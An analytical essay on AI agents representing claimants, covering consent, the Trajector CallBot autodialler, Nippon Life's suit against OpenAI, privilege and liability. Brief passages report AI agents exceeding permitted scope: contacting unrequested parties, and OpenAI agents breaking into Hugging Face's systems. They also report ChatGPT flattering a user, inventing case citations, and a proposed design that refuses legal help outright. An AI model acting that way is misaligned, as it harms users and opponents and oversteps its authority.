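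Making an AI system a legal person would do little for the warehouse worker. A law firm can be a legal person, but Social Security still refuses to appoint one as her representative. In most American courts, a corporation cannot argue its own case without a lawyer. An AI system with legal rights but no money also could not compensate anyone it had harmed. It could carry insurance, but the company that runs it can already buy insurance.

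### Can consent justify risks to other people?

The worker's consent is a good reason to let her take risks with her own case, but a much weaker reason to impose risks on an opponent or an institution that has not agreed to them.

Agency law protects the party an agent deals with. An insurer can rely on what the driver led it to believe about her brother's authority, claim against him if he had none, or refuse to deal with him. If the driver used an AI agent instead, a claim against it would be worthless, and if the insurer had to honour her choice, it could not refuse to deal with the AI. To protect the insurer, the law could hold the driver to everything her AI agent agreed to, including its mistakes. But she would then be worse off than if she had appointed her brother, whom she could at least sue.

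Even that rule would not cover every cost. Suppose a dismissed employee's AI agent invents a conversation with a manager, and the employer spends $20,000 disproving it. The employee accepted responsibility when he appointed the AI agent, but he has no job or savings, so the employer will probably never recover the money.

Supporters can reply that people without lawyers already impose such burdens, as do the well-meaning relatives who represent them. Institutions accept this because the alternative is to shut these people out. This is a good reply for any single case, but a popular AI agent could repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. Nobody would have consented to that combined risk, because each user would have consented only to the risk in their own case.

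Consent should therefore count for more in a disability appeal, where no opponent has to pay for a defence, than in a claim against an employer. Even so, suppose the worker tells her AI agent that it may accept any start date up to 1 March, and it accepts 1 June. If the agency holds her to the later date, she loses three months of back payments. If it lets her withdraw, the judge has to reopen a case that seemed finished. The agency could avoid the problem by telephoning her to confirm the date, but then the AI agent would only be her messenger.

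## Consent: what the person must approve and when approval is not enough

In practice, the four positions differ first on how much the worker has to approve herself. If the AI agent is her instrument, she should approve every step that matters, and if it is an unlicensed helper, everything that goes to the agency. A lawyer supervising the agent would ask her only about the big decisions. Supporters of the fourth position think one broad permission could be enough, as it would be if her nephew were acting for her.

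A person's permission is not enough if she did not understand it, if it does not cover the act, if it has ended, or if nobody else can do the act for her.

### What she understood and what she permitted

Contract terms usually bind a person who clicks "I agree", whether or not they understood the terms, as long as they had a fair chance to read them. This rule may be tolerable for a music subscription, but it is a poor one for a permission that lets software disclose medical records or give up months of benefits.

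*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains why consent given with a single click works poorly for AI agents. Normally, a person consents to one action, and the consent ends when that action is done. An AI agent can turn one request into a long series of smaller actions, retry the ones that fail, and pass some to other services or AI agents. Someone who asks it to "handle my appeal" can't have had all of these actions in mind, and may share data with companies they never meant to deal with.

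The same paper predicts that asking her to approve every step would fail as a remedy, because cookie banners have already trained people to click without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely even software practitioners watched an AI agent depended partly on time and fatigue. A claimant in pain would probably tire sooner than they would.

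That study also recommends separating what an agent is able to do from what the user asked for. Suppose the worker connects her email account so that the agent can write to her clinic. This also lets the agent write to her former employer, which she never asked for. If the clinic does not reply, the agent might ask the employer for her sick-leave records instead. Her nephew would probably realise that she might not want her old boss to know about the appeal, but an AI agent needs a limit that still applies when its plan changes.

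### How a permission ends

If the worker dismisses her nephew, she tells him and the agency. Dismissing an AI agent can be harder, because her decision also has to reach every service and every other agent working on the task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that most commercial agents let users change or withdraw permissions, while few systems in the research literature do. Even when withdrawal works, it only prevents further steps and will not retrieve a medical file that the agent has already sent to another company.

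Permissions can also end automatically. Under US Department of Veterans Affairs rules, a veteran with a general representative can authorise someone else to handle one particular claim. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, that person's authority replaces the general representative's only for that claim and only while it is pending. An AI agent's permission could end in the same way, when the case it covers ends.

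### What nobody else can do for her

The worker must swear to any sworn statement herself, even if an AI agent drafted it. The agent also can't testify for her about how her back feels when she lifts a box, because witnesses describe what they themselves saw, did or felt.

The rules for settlements are less strict. A lawyer may deliver a client's acceptance, but the decision belongs to the client, and for some claims the law also controls how the client reaches it. An American employer that asks a worker aged 40 or over to give up age-discrimination claims in a severance agreement must allow at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven days after signing to withdraw. In Great Britain, an employee can generally sign away statutory employment claims in a private settlement only after taking advice from an independent adviser, such as a lawyer or a certified union official. An AI agent does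 not qualify as an adviser, so an employee who relied on one and clicked "accept" might still be free to sue. The employer therefore has good reason to ask who advised the employee.

### Signing a form and clicking a button

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Powers of attorney* normally requires a veteran who wants a representative to sign a form naming a person or a veterans' organisation. Under one archived Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) form, the organisation needed further written consent to pass especially sensitive records, such as those about HIV, to anyone except VA or the veterans' appeals court. The permission given on the form lasted until the veteran revoked it in writing or appointed someone else. On a later VA form, the veteran also confirms that the organisation will not charge for its services.

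These forms, like Social Security's Form SSA-1696, show the agency whom it is dealing with. But when a claimant consents by clicking a button in an app, usually only the company that runs the app has a record, so the agency cannot tell what she permitted or whether she has since changed her mind.

A signature does not prove that the person understood the form, but the agency has a copy, so the company that profits from the permission is not the only one that can say what it covered.

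### CallBot

The Florida company Trajector Medical charges veterans for help with disability claims, although VA has not accredited it. The Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Law* (2026) explains that people need accreditation to help prepare, present or pursue a VA claim, and that VA's definition of preparation includes giving advice, gathering evidence and filling out forms. Accredited lawyers and claims agents may charge only for work done after VA's initial decision. Congress repealed the criminal penalties for illegal fees in 2006, so VA can do little to unaccredited companies except send warning letters and refer them to other authorities. It sent Trajector letters in 2017 and 2022.

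Trajector's fee is five times the increase in a veteran's monthly payment, so the company needs to know when a payment goes up, which VA will not tell it. NPR's December 2025 investigation, *This company charges disabled vets millions*, described how the company found out. Staff originally worked through a printed list, calling a VA hotline meant for veterans and entering each client's Social Security number and date of birth. Developers then automated the calls with a program named CallBot. If a call showed that a payment had increased, the company sent a bill.

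Former employees told NPR that CallBot could make 20 calls at once and ran for days at a time, checking on tens of thousands of veterans. NPR's *Bill aims to stop 'claim sharks' from targeting disabled vets* reported tens of thousands of calls a month. Former workers said VA at one point blocked the numbers Trajector was calling from.

Trajector says the veterans consented. It told NPR that it looks only at information that veterans have authorised it in writing to access, and its contracts say that it will use their personal details to access VA "reporting systems". That is a very vague name for a telephone line that reads out someone's income, and none of the veterans NPR spoke to had understood the clause to mean that the company would keep checking their payments in order to bill them. NPR heard from 60 veterans who had hired the company, but people with a grievance are more likely to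 talk to a reporter, so nobody knows how common the misunderstanding was.

The permission was also hard to end. Dustin, a former Army Ranger, emailed Trajector after a month to cancel, then applied with free help from an accredited representative. When VA approved his claim, Trajector billed him $4,500 and said he could not cancel the contract. Vernell Armstrong, a Navy veteran, lost the claim Trajector had helped with, then won an appeal on her own and received a bill for $877.55. Former employees said that the company had not removed inactive clients from CallBot's list and that the system could not identify who had earned an increase.

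A review step can still let through a statement that the person making it does not believe, as happened to Erik Jensen, a retired Navy officer. Trajector emailed him a link to 28 pages of completed claim forms, including first-person statements about his health that he had not written. One blamed his sleep apnoea on knee injuries, which he thought was wrong. He meant to correct the forms but clicked "submit" by accident, then saw a confirmation page stating that they had been faxed to VA. VA raised his disability rating from 60 to 100 per cent, and he paid Trajector $12,000. The company denies that it prepares or files claims, and says the website was a separate platform.

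CallBot was an automatic dialler that entered numbers into a telephone menu and recorded the answers. Unlike a modern AI agent, it did not plan or hold a conversation. But it shows how software can use one old permission thousands of times, for a purpose few clients had noticed and long after some of them thought they had left. An AI agent that can talk could do the same on lines where a human clerk answers.

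Automated checking is sometimes welcome. The War Horse, a non-profit newsroom that worked with NPR, reported that another company, Veteran Benefits Guide, also uses an autodialler and says its customers agree to it. One customer, Gage Coons, was happy to pay about $5,000 after his rating rose from 50 to 90 per cent. A veteran who knows about the calls and wants them has a much weaker complaint than Armstrong.

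### When the client approves everything

In a case against Trajector's competitor Veterans Guardian, a court has since decided how much a client's approval counts. The company's employees called VA's payment line more than 250,000 times. The company drafted claims, filled in the forms and emailed them to clients to check. It then mailed paper copies with "sign here" labels and a stamped envelope. Clients signed and sent the forms themselves, and their contracts stated that the company was not their agent.

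Federal judge Catherine Eagles ruled in May, in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), that Veterans Guardian was acting as an unaccredited agent because of the work it did, regardless of what the contract called that work. The clients' final decision to file did not change this, since veterans normally have to sign and attest to their claims no matter who prepares them.

The ruling weakens a common defence of AI tools, that the company represents nobody because the user approves everything. If a company charged veterans for an AI system that prepared their claims, Eagles's reasoning would probably make the company an agent too, even if the veterans approved every step. But she was interpreting a statute on veterans' benefits, and other laws define representation differently. A federal appeals court has also expressed serious doubt that New Jersey's similar ban on fees is compatible with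 free speech. Eagles thought the company's free-speech argument in her case was weak, and left its liability under state law for a later order.

### The lawsuits and the auto-dialler bill

No court has yet decided whether Trajector's clients validly consented to CallBot. Veterans filed two proposed class actions in spring 2026. One, filed on 10 April, alleges that the company used veterans' details without adequate consent or disclosure, according to *Disabled Veterans Charged Up to $20K to File VA Benefits Claims*. Trajector says the suit has no merit. According to Morgan & Morgan's *The Trajector Lawsuits Explained* (2026), both cases were already on hold while the company sought arbitration, and were halted again when it and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 23 July.

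State investigations are continuing despite the bankruptcy. NPR's *States threaten action against company earning millions off disabled vets* (2026) reported that the attorneys general of New York and Illinois told the bankruptcy court in September that they intended to sue. They are also investigating whether Trajector misused veterans' personal information through "callbots". The company denies the allegations. Its group had a combined income of nearly $280 million in 2025. The group includes a business that prepares Social Security claims, so the warehouse worker could be a customer.

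In March 2026, Representatives Chris Pappas and Don Bacon introduced the *Veterans Benefits Information Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives to ban such calls. The bill covers equipment that can call a federal agency's number repeatedly and exchange information without further human involvement. Only the person the information is about would be allowed to operate it. Trajector told NPR that it supports the bill.

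Despite its title, the bill would apply to calls to every federal agency, and it has no exception for consent. It does not define "operated", so if the worker had an AI agent telephone Social Security, the call might be legal or illegal depending on whether she or the company running the agent counted as the operator. Her nephew could not use his own AI agent to ask about her case, even if she had appointed him as her representative. Lawmakers could allow his call by exempting callers whose authority is already on file with the agency, though this would still exclude CallBot.

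The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, and PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists no recorded vote. In June, Pappas and Senator Richard Blumenthal included a similar ban in a broader bill, the SAFEGUARD Veterans Act, which would also restore criminal penalties for unaccredited companies that charge for claims help (Office of Rep. Chris Pappas, *Pappas, Blumenthal Introduce New Comprehensive Legislation to Crack Down on Claim Sharks*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

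### Helping someone decide, or deciding for them

Illness, injury or dementia can make it hard for a person to give permission. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up or communicate a choice. Before concluding that someone lacks capacity, others must take all practicable steps to help them decide, and may not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity.

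An AI agent could be good at this kind of help. It could put an agency's letter into plain words, read it aloud, and go through it again the next morning, when a person on strong painkillers may think more clearly. It could also steer her choice. If it marks the later start date as "recommended" and she taps the button, nobody can tell whether she weighed three months of payments against the risk of losing. A better design would describe both options in the same way and ask her to explain her choice in her own words.

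If the person cannot decide with help, someone else needs legal power to decide for them. Ordinary authority usually ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, but a lasting power of attorney is designed to continue. In England and Wales, only an adult human can hold one, except for trust corporations that manage property and money. VA's rules also let someone else, such as a spouse, sign the appointment form for an incapacitated claimant who has no guardian.

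An AI agent might not notice that its user has lost capacity, and might keep acting on consent that is no longer valid. Well-meaning relatives can cause a similar problem. If a daughter logs in as her father and tells an AI agent to pursue his claim, the agent has only her consent.

### What the worker would have to approve

The worker does not need to approve every email. One permission at the start could cover steps that are easy to undo and reveal nothing new, as long as it names the appeal, the clinics and an end date.

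| Step in the appeal | Could one permission at the start cover it? | What needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| Request records | Yes, from the clinics she named, with her signed release | Contacting anyone else, such as her former employer |
| Track deadlines and ask for dates or blank forms | Yes | Nothing, unless the agency asks about her case |
| Request a hearing | Yes, once she has decided to appeal | Withdrawing the request |
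| Draft the grounds of appeal | Yes | The facts and arguments, before they go to the agency |
| Answer the agency's questions | No | Each answer |
| Describe her pain and daily life | No | The words have to be hers, and she signs them |
| Accept a later start date | Only up to an exact date that she set in advance | Any later date, after the agent tells her what it would cost |
| Give evidence at the hearing | No | She has to do this herself |

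This would leave her with perhaps six or seven real decisions instead of a hundred prompts, few enough that she might read them all. She may still be too ill to answer one in time. The agent could then take a step that protects her position, such as requesting a hearing before the deadline if she has already decided to appeal, but it should never give anything up because she didn't answer.

Whatever she permits, Social Security can still refuse to deal with the agent.

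### How to find out whether people understand

Surveys about what people would like to delegate are weak evidence. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked participants about hypothetical tasks and acknowledges that their preferences may change once they experience real errors. It also asked its open-ended question only of people at least somewhat willing to involve AI, so it reveals little about why others refuse.

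In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants went through a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. One group allowed or denied each action. Another let the assistant handle whatever it judged to fit the request and ask when it was unsure. A third wrote standing rules beforehand. Researchers could run the same comparison with a benefits appeal, include a few steps that go beyond what the claimant asked for, and count how many of those steps each group stopped.

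The participants would have to resemble claimants. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asks whether people are unhappy with an AI agent because it made mistakes or because it went further than they had allowed. But its 20 participants had all used ChatGPT, and most had also tried other AI tools, so its results might not apply to a 60-year-old warehouse worker who has never used a chatbot.

A useful test would be to ask people, a week after they give permission, whom the agent may contact, what it may disclose, what it may agree to and how to stop it. Researchers would compare the answers with the agent's actual settings. They could then have people withdraw permission and count the actions taken afterwards by the agent and any service it had passed work to.

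A study could test whether people read drafts before approving them by inserting a false statement, such as a clinic visit that never happened, and counting how many people notice it before they sign. This would tell us more than approval rates alone, since people may approve drafts without reading them.

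## Accountability: who answers when the AI agent is wrong

The worker can approve every step and still lose benefits because of a mistake she could not see. Suppose her AI agent misreads the date on the refusal letter and requests the hearing two weeks late. Social Security normally allows 60 days from the day a claimant receives the decision. It can accept a late request for good cause, such as a serious illness, but its regulations do not list software errors as an example. If the judge dismisses the request, the worker could lose months of benefits.

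That loss could fall on the worker, a professional who supervised the agent, the company that offered it to her as a service, or the developer that trained the model inside it. In practice the worker bears it first, and the others pay only if she can make them.

### The user pays first

People who hire human lawyers also bear the consequences of their lawyers' mistakes. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), the US Supreme Court let a trial judge throw out an injured man's case because his lawyer had missed a conference. The man had chosen the lawyer, so he had to accept the consequences. But he could sue the lawyer for negligence, and most lawyers can pay.

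Jonathan Karlen lost a wage case in Missouri and appealed without a lawyer. Almost all the cases cited in his brief were invented. Karlen told the court that he had paid an online consultant, who claimed to be a California lawyer, to write the brief, and that he had not known the consultant would use AI. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's costs. Because Karlen had filed the brief, the court could penalise him without finding the consultant.

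*GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) mentions that penalty and a $2,900 fine for another self-represented litigant in Michigan. Other judges have been more lenient. In January 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago declined to punish a man it suspected of citing cases made up by an AI system, but warned that people without lawyers must still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy.

It makes sense for a court to start with the user, because the user is the only one of the four before it. If litigants could excuse errors by blaming the software, they would have little reason to check its output. But the user is also the least likely to spot an invented case, and often the least able to pay.

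Whether she can recover the loss depends on whom she dealt with. A negligent lawyer has to compensate her if she can show that she would probably have won. A company selling an AI agent will rely on its terms. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. For someone who had paid $20 a month for that year, the cap was $240.

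Companies have had less success avoiding liability for what their own chatbots tell customers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and awarded him about C$812. Moffatt had relied on an airline's statement about its own fares. A claimant has a harder case against an AI company whose chatbot misstates Social Security's rules, particularly if she has accepted terms telling her not to rely on its answers.

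Opponents have no contract with the AI company at all. An insurer in that position has brought the most important case so far.

### What Nippon Life says happened

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose staff had disability insurance from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, she claimed benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a settlement payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, which meant she could not bring the same case again.

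A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and that she wanted to reopen it. He said that was impossible. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

The motion relied on a federal rule that lets a judge reopen a finished case on a few narrow grounds, including new evidence and misconduct by an opponent. Dela Torre argued that her former lawyer had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and that she had seen some of the terms only later. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that she simply had "second thoughts". The rule was real, however, and she had entered the case two days before its one-year deadline for claims of new evidence or misconduct.

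Nippon counts 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. It says she then added the insurer to a second lawsuit and filed 44 motions and similar papers there, plus 14 requests that the judge accept facts without proof. According to Nippon, ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of them.

Part of Nippon's evidence is a citation to a non-existent 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*. When someone later asked ChatGPT about the case, it described the same decision. The citation may be a garbled version of a real one, since the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name about an arbitration clause in 2011. The match is decent evidence that Dela Torre used ChatGPT for that paper, but weaker evidence about her other papers. For those, Nippon relies mainly on formatting, icons and tone, though Dela Torre has herself described ChatGPT in court papers as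 a tool for people without lawyers.

### Three legal theories

Nippon's first claim is tortious interference with a contract, which means wrongfully causing someone to break an agreement. Under Illinois law, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to breach it. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew because she had described the settlement to ChatGPT. One difficulty is that, by Nippon's own account, she had asked her lawyer to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT. The chatbot may have given her a way to do what she already wanted.

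The second claim is abuse of process, the use of court procedures for an improper purpose. Nippon says Dela Torre filed papers out of anger, to punish the company, and that OpenAI aided her. It argues that she could not have produced so many filings alone, since she had no legal training and said she had trouble using her hands. That is believable, but it shows only that ChatGPT made the filings possible, as a word processor does. Nippon needs to show that OpenAI knowingly took part.

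The third claim is unauthorised practice of law. Nippon relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, which forbids anyone to practise law without a licence and covers people who do so "directly or indirectly". The state's Supreme Court applied this statute in 1841 when it rejected Thomas Morgan's signature as another man's agent. Illinois also has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls the 1917 statute the obvious fit, but Nippon did not use it. That choice lets OpenAI argue about whether software can be an unlicensed practitioner, when the simpler question is whether a company supplied legal services.

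Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke the law and to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois or giving Dela Torre legal help. Dela Torre is not a party to this lawsuit, so the court could cut off that help without her having a say.

### "A helpful tool"

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It said Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judges in her own cases should deal with any bad arguments. OpenAI also said a program that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of Nippon's claims require.

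OpenAI praises ChatGPT for helping people without lawyers while describing it as a mere text predictor. Kalish thinks this is inconsistent, but a tool can be useful without knowing anything. The weakness in OpenAI's argument is that Nippon sued the company, not ChatGPT, and the company is plainly a legal person that can have knowledge and intentions through its staff.

Nippon's reply argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed its intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon's original complaint describes automated safety systems and human reviewers, but does not allege that any employee read her chats. Two ChatGPT users alleged in a proposed class action in September that outside reviewers read millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Even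 if they did, it would not follow that any of them read Dela Torre's.

Accepting the monitoring argument could also give companies a reason to monitor less, since they would be liable for whatever their safety systems might have noticed.

Nippon later pointed the judge to OpenAI's account of how its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon says contradicts what OpenAI has said about text prediction. The comparison is a stretch, because those agents were pursuing a goal through many steps in 2026, while Dela Torre began asking ChatGPT for drafts in January 2025.

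The judge had not ruled on OpenAI's motion when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. A decision to let the case continue would not mean that Nippon's allegations are true, because a judge generally assumes they are at this stage.

### A badly designed product?

Eran Kahana, a technology lawyer, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that Nippon has chosen the wrong main legal theory against OpenAI. He would treat the company as a manufacturer. Under American product liability law, a design can be defective if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. A court could then ask what OpenAI should have built into ChatGPT, without deciding whether software can practise law.

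Kahana's alternative design would refuse to give conclusions about a user's own legal situation, and the user could not override this. The system would state what information it lacked about the court and the case, and a third party would vet it before release. Disclaimers would not be a defence, because a manufacturer cannot fix a dangerous design by warning people against its obvious use.

Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* supports the theory with two March 2026 verdicts against Meta. The New Mexico verdict led to $375 million in penalties against Meta for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. In California, a jury awarded $6 million after finding that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed platforms that caused addiction and mental harm. Both cases suggest that courts will look closely at how companies design software.

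But those cases concerned injured or endangered people, while Nippon lost money on lawyers. In *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), the Illinois Supreme Court generally barred product liability claims for purely financial loss. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only death, injury and property damage. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly include software but do not compensate for financial loss alone. A lost appeal or legal bills would fall outside all three unless a court found an exception.

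Kahana's safeguard would also remove the help that people without lawyers most need. A tool that refuses to discuss a user's own case could not tell the warehouse worker that the agency had overlooked her surgeon's note. A narrower duty that still let ChatGPT answer her questions would be easier to defend. For example, it would be reasonable to require OpenAI to make ChatGPT check that a case exists before citing it, or warn a user that a signed release usually ends the matter.

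### Can a company intend what its AI system does?

OpenAI says an AI system cannot intend anything. Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. In the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who said he had been joking had to sell his farm because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' intentions to them. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional where that served the purpose of the legal rule, then attribute it to a human or company, without making the system a legal person.

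To test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts normally associate with intent, researchers told an agent to build a small web service and then sabotaged its work. In 50 trials, the agent faced missing software, blocked files, conflicts between programs and corrupted settings. It hardly ever repeated a failed command and instead tried other approaches, sometimes switching programming languages. It did not always finish, but it never substituted a different goal. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of sabotage than in the mildest trials, apparently because small fixes were useless and it had to start again.

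These are good reasons to reject the idea that nobody is responsible when an AI agent chooses its own methods. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), at the law firm Jones Walker, interpret the work the same way. However, the experiment gives Nippon only limited support, because the agent stuck to the goal its user had set. If persistence is evidence of anyone's intention, that intention may be Dela Torre's, and Nippon still needs a separate reason to attribute it to OpenAI. Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he runs Norm Ai, which promotes the research in *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*.

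*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, 2025) instead treats AI agents as actors that can have legal duties of their own. Developers would design agents to obey those duties. This could prevent some harm, but an injured person would still need a human or a company to sue.

### Duties that a company could take on

A human representative owes loyalty, confidentiality and competence to the person they represent, and candour to the institution. The American Bar Association applied these duties to AI in 2024, telling lawyers to understand the tools they use, protect clients' information and review what the tools produce. A self-represented user has no such professional duties, and neither does the company whose AI agent she uses. Legislators could impose similar duties on the company.

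| Duty | What a human representative owes | What a company could owe | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Puts the person's interests first and avoids conflicts | No payment from insurers, employers or others on the opposing side | Someone who notices that this particular person is being pushed into a bad deal |
| Confidentiality | Keeps the person's secrets | Limits on storage, training, human review and disclosure | Usually, legal privilege |
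| Competence | Knows the rules and prepares properly | Testing on realistic cases, updates when rules change, alerts before deadlines | Personal judgment about an unusual case |
| Candour | Does not mislead the institution, and corrects false statements | Checks on citations, and a ban on helping with facts the user has admitted are false | A person whom the judge can question about this case |

A human representative's duty of competence is the easiest to transfer to the company that provides an AI agent, because the company can test the agent in advance. It could reasonably promise to compensate users if the agent miscounts a deadline. The duty of candour is harder to transfer, because the company seldom knows whether a user is telling the truth. But the company could be better than a human representative at warning users about errors. If it discovers that its agent has been citing a repealed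 rule, it can search every case and warn all the affected users the same day.

An AI company's duty to catch abusive claims can also conflict with its duty of confidentiality, because reading chats to find those claims intrudes on the confidences of honest users. Lawyers face the same conflict, but their profession has spent a long time working out when they may break a confidence. An AI company would need a written rule on when it reads chats, who reads them, and when it tells anyone else.

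### Are conversations with an AI system private?

Attorney–client privilege usually prevents the other side in a case from reading confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. A separate American rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Two federal judges applied these rules to AI chats on 10 February 2026 and reached different results.

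Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned that prosecutors were investigating him and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to help him plan his defence. He later gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of the documents when they searched his home, and prosecutors wanted to read them.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents Heppner had created with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff thought Claude "might arguably" have counted as a lawyer's assistant if Heppner's lawyers had told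 him to use it. They had not, so the documents were not work product. Giving them to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived any privilege in the legal advice he had typed into Claude.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, the plaintiff represented herself and used ChatGPT to prepare. According to Stanford Law School, Magistrate Judge Patti held that her material was protected work product. She was acting as her own counsel, so no lawyer's instruction was missing. In that part of the country, a person gives up work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, and Patti regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom the plaintiff had disclosed anything.

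Much of the conflict between the rulings disappears on a close reading, since Heppner had lawyers and Warner did not. Kahana thinks all of it does, but the judges also disagree about the purpose of work product protection. Rakoff says it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, which would leave self-represented litigants with little protection. The federal rule for civil cases covers material prepared by a party as well as by the party's representative, so Patti's view seems better for people without lawyers, though neither ruling binds other courts.

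Nippon's complaint describes both the letter from Dela Torre's lawyer and the question she asked ChatGPT about it. She had lawyers at first and then represented herself, so chats only days apart might differ in whether they are protected. Under Rakoff's reasoning, uploading the letter could by itself have waived her privilege in it.

Attorney–client privilege does not cover what the warehouse worker tells an AI system, and it would not cover a conversation with her nephew about her case either. But she would probably tell her nephew less, and he would not keep a searchable transcript. American courts have recognised a privilege for registered patent agents who are not lawyers, so lawmakers could create one for approved AI services too. They would have to require confidentiality first, because a privilege makes little sense for chats that a company may hand to others.

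England draws similar distinctions. In a 2013 case about accountants, the UK Supreme Court limited legal advice privilege to advice from lawyers. A separate litigation privilege can protect a party's confidential communications with other people if they are made mainly to prepare for a case. A self-represented litigant might therefore argue that chats about a claim are protected, though the AI company's confidentiality terms would again matter. Until courts settle the point, a cautious user in either country would keep lawyers' letters and damaging admissions out of a consumer chatbot.

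### Registration, insurance and bonds

Professional discipline is meant to keep bad representatives out. It also gives the remaining ones something to lose and sometimes gets clients their money back. No single substitute that would apply to AI companies does all three.

California already regulates people who prepare legal documents without being lawyers. These legal document assistants may fill in forms at a customer's direction but may not give legal advice. They must register with the county and post a bond, a guarantee from a surety company that pays customers who win a claim for wrongdoing. The bond is $25,000 for an individual and up to $100,000 for a large firm. If Karlen's consultant had followed such rules, Karlen would at least have had a registered name, an address and a bond to claim against.

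Registration would help with AI companies too, mostly by letting injured users find out whom to sue and by making it harder for a company that a regulator has removed to come back under another name. It would reveal little about the quality of the agent.

Bonds of this size suit a business whose mistakes each affect one client. If an AI agent miscounted the same deadline for 2,000 claimants and each lost three months of benefits at $1,500 a month, their losses would total $9 million. A $100,000 bond would pay each of them $50. A regulator could set the bond according to the number of users, but a start-up might then be unable to afford it.

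Insurance copes better with large losses because the company pays a premium instead of setting aside the whole sum. Solicitors' firms in England that operate as companies, including Garfield, must carry at least £3 million of cover for each claim. Insurers also have reason to ask how a company tests its agent and to charge more if the testing is poor. But they dislike risks in which thousands of customers make the same claim at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A rule requiring insurance would have to specify that the policy covers the agent's own errors, or a company could comply by buying a policy that covers almost nothing.

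Liability insurance also pays only when the company is legally liable. If the company's terms limit a user's claim to $240, the insurer will pay no more than that. Lawmakers would therefore have to stop companies from excluding liability for basic failures, such as missing a deadline the agent had agreed to track. New York's amended chatbot bill, which targets impersonation, would not do this.

The developer and the deployer should not always share liability equally. Suppose a start-up sells a benefits agent built on a large developer's model. The start-up decides which deadlines the agent tracks and what it tells customers, so the start-up should normally be liable for a missed deadline. The developer is better placed to stop the model from inventing cases, and could owe the start-up or its customers compensation if it knew about a recurring fault and concealed it. But the developer should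 not have to pay for every failed argument, because a $10 million claim over a single user would give it good reason to make its model refuse all legal questions.

These measures would do little to help an opponent facing baseless claims from someone with no money. Federal judges can act more directly by requiring a litigant with a record of abusive filings to get permission before filing again. The order works whether the next filing comes from the litigant, a friend or an AI agent. It costs the opponent far less than a second lawsuit against the software company, and it doesn't affect the software's other users.

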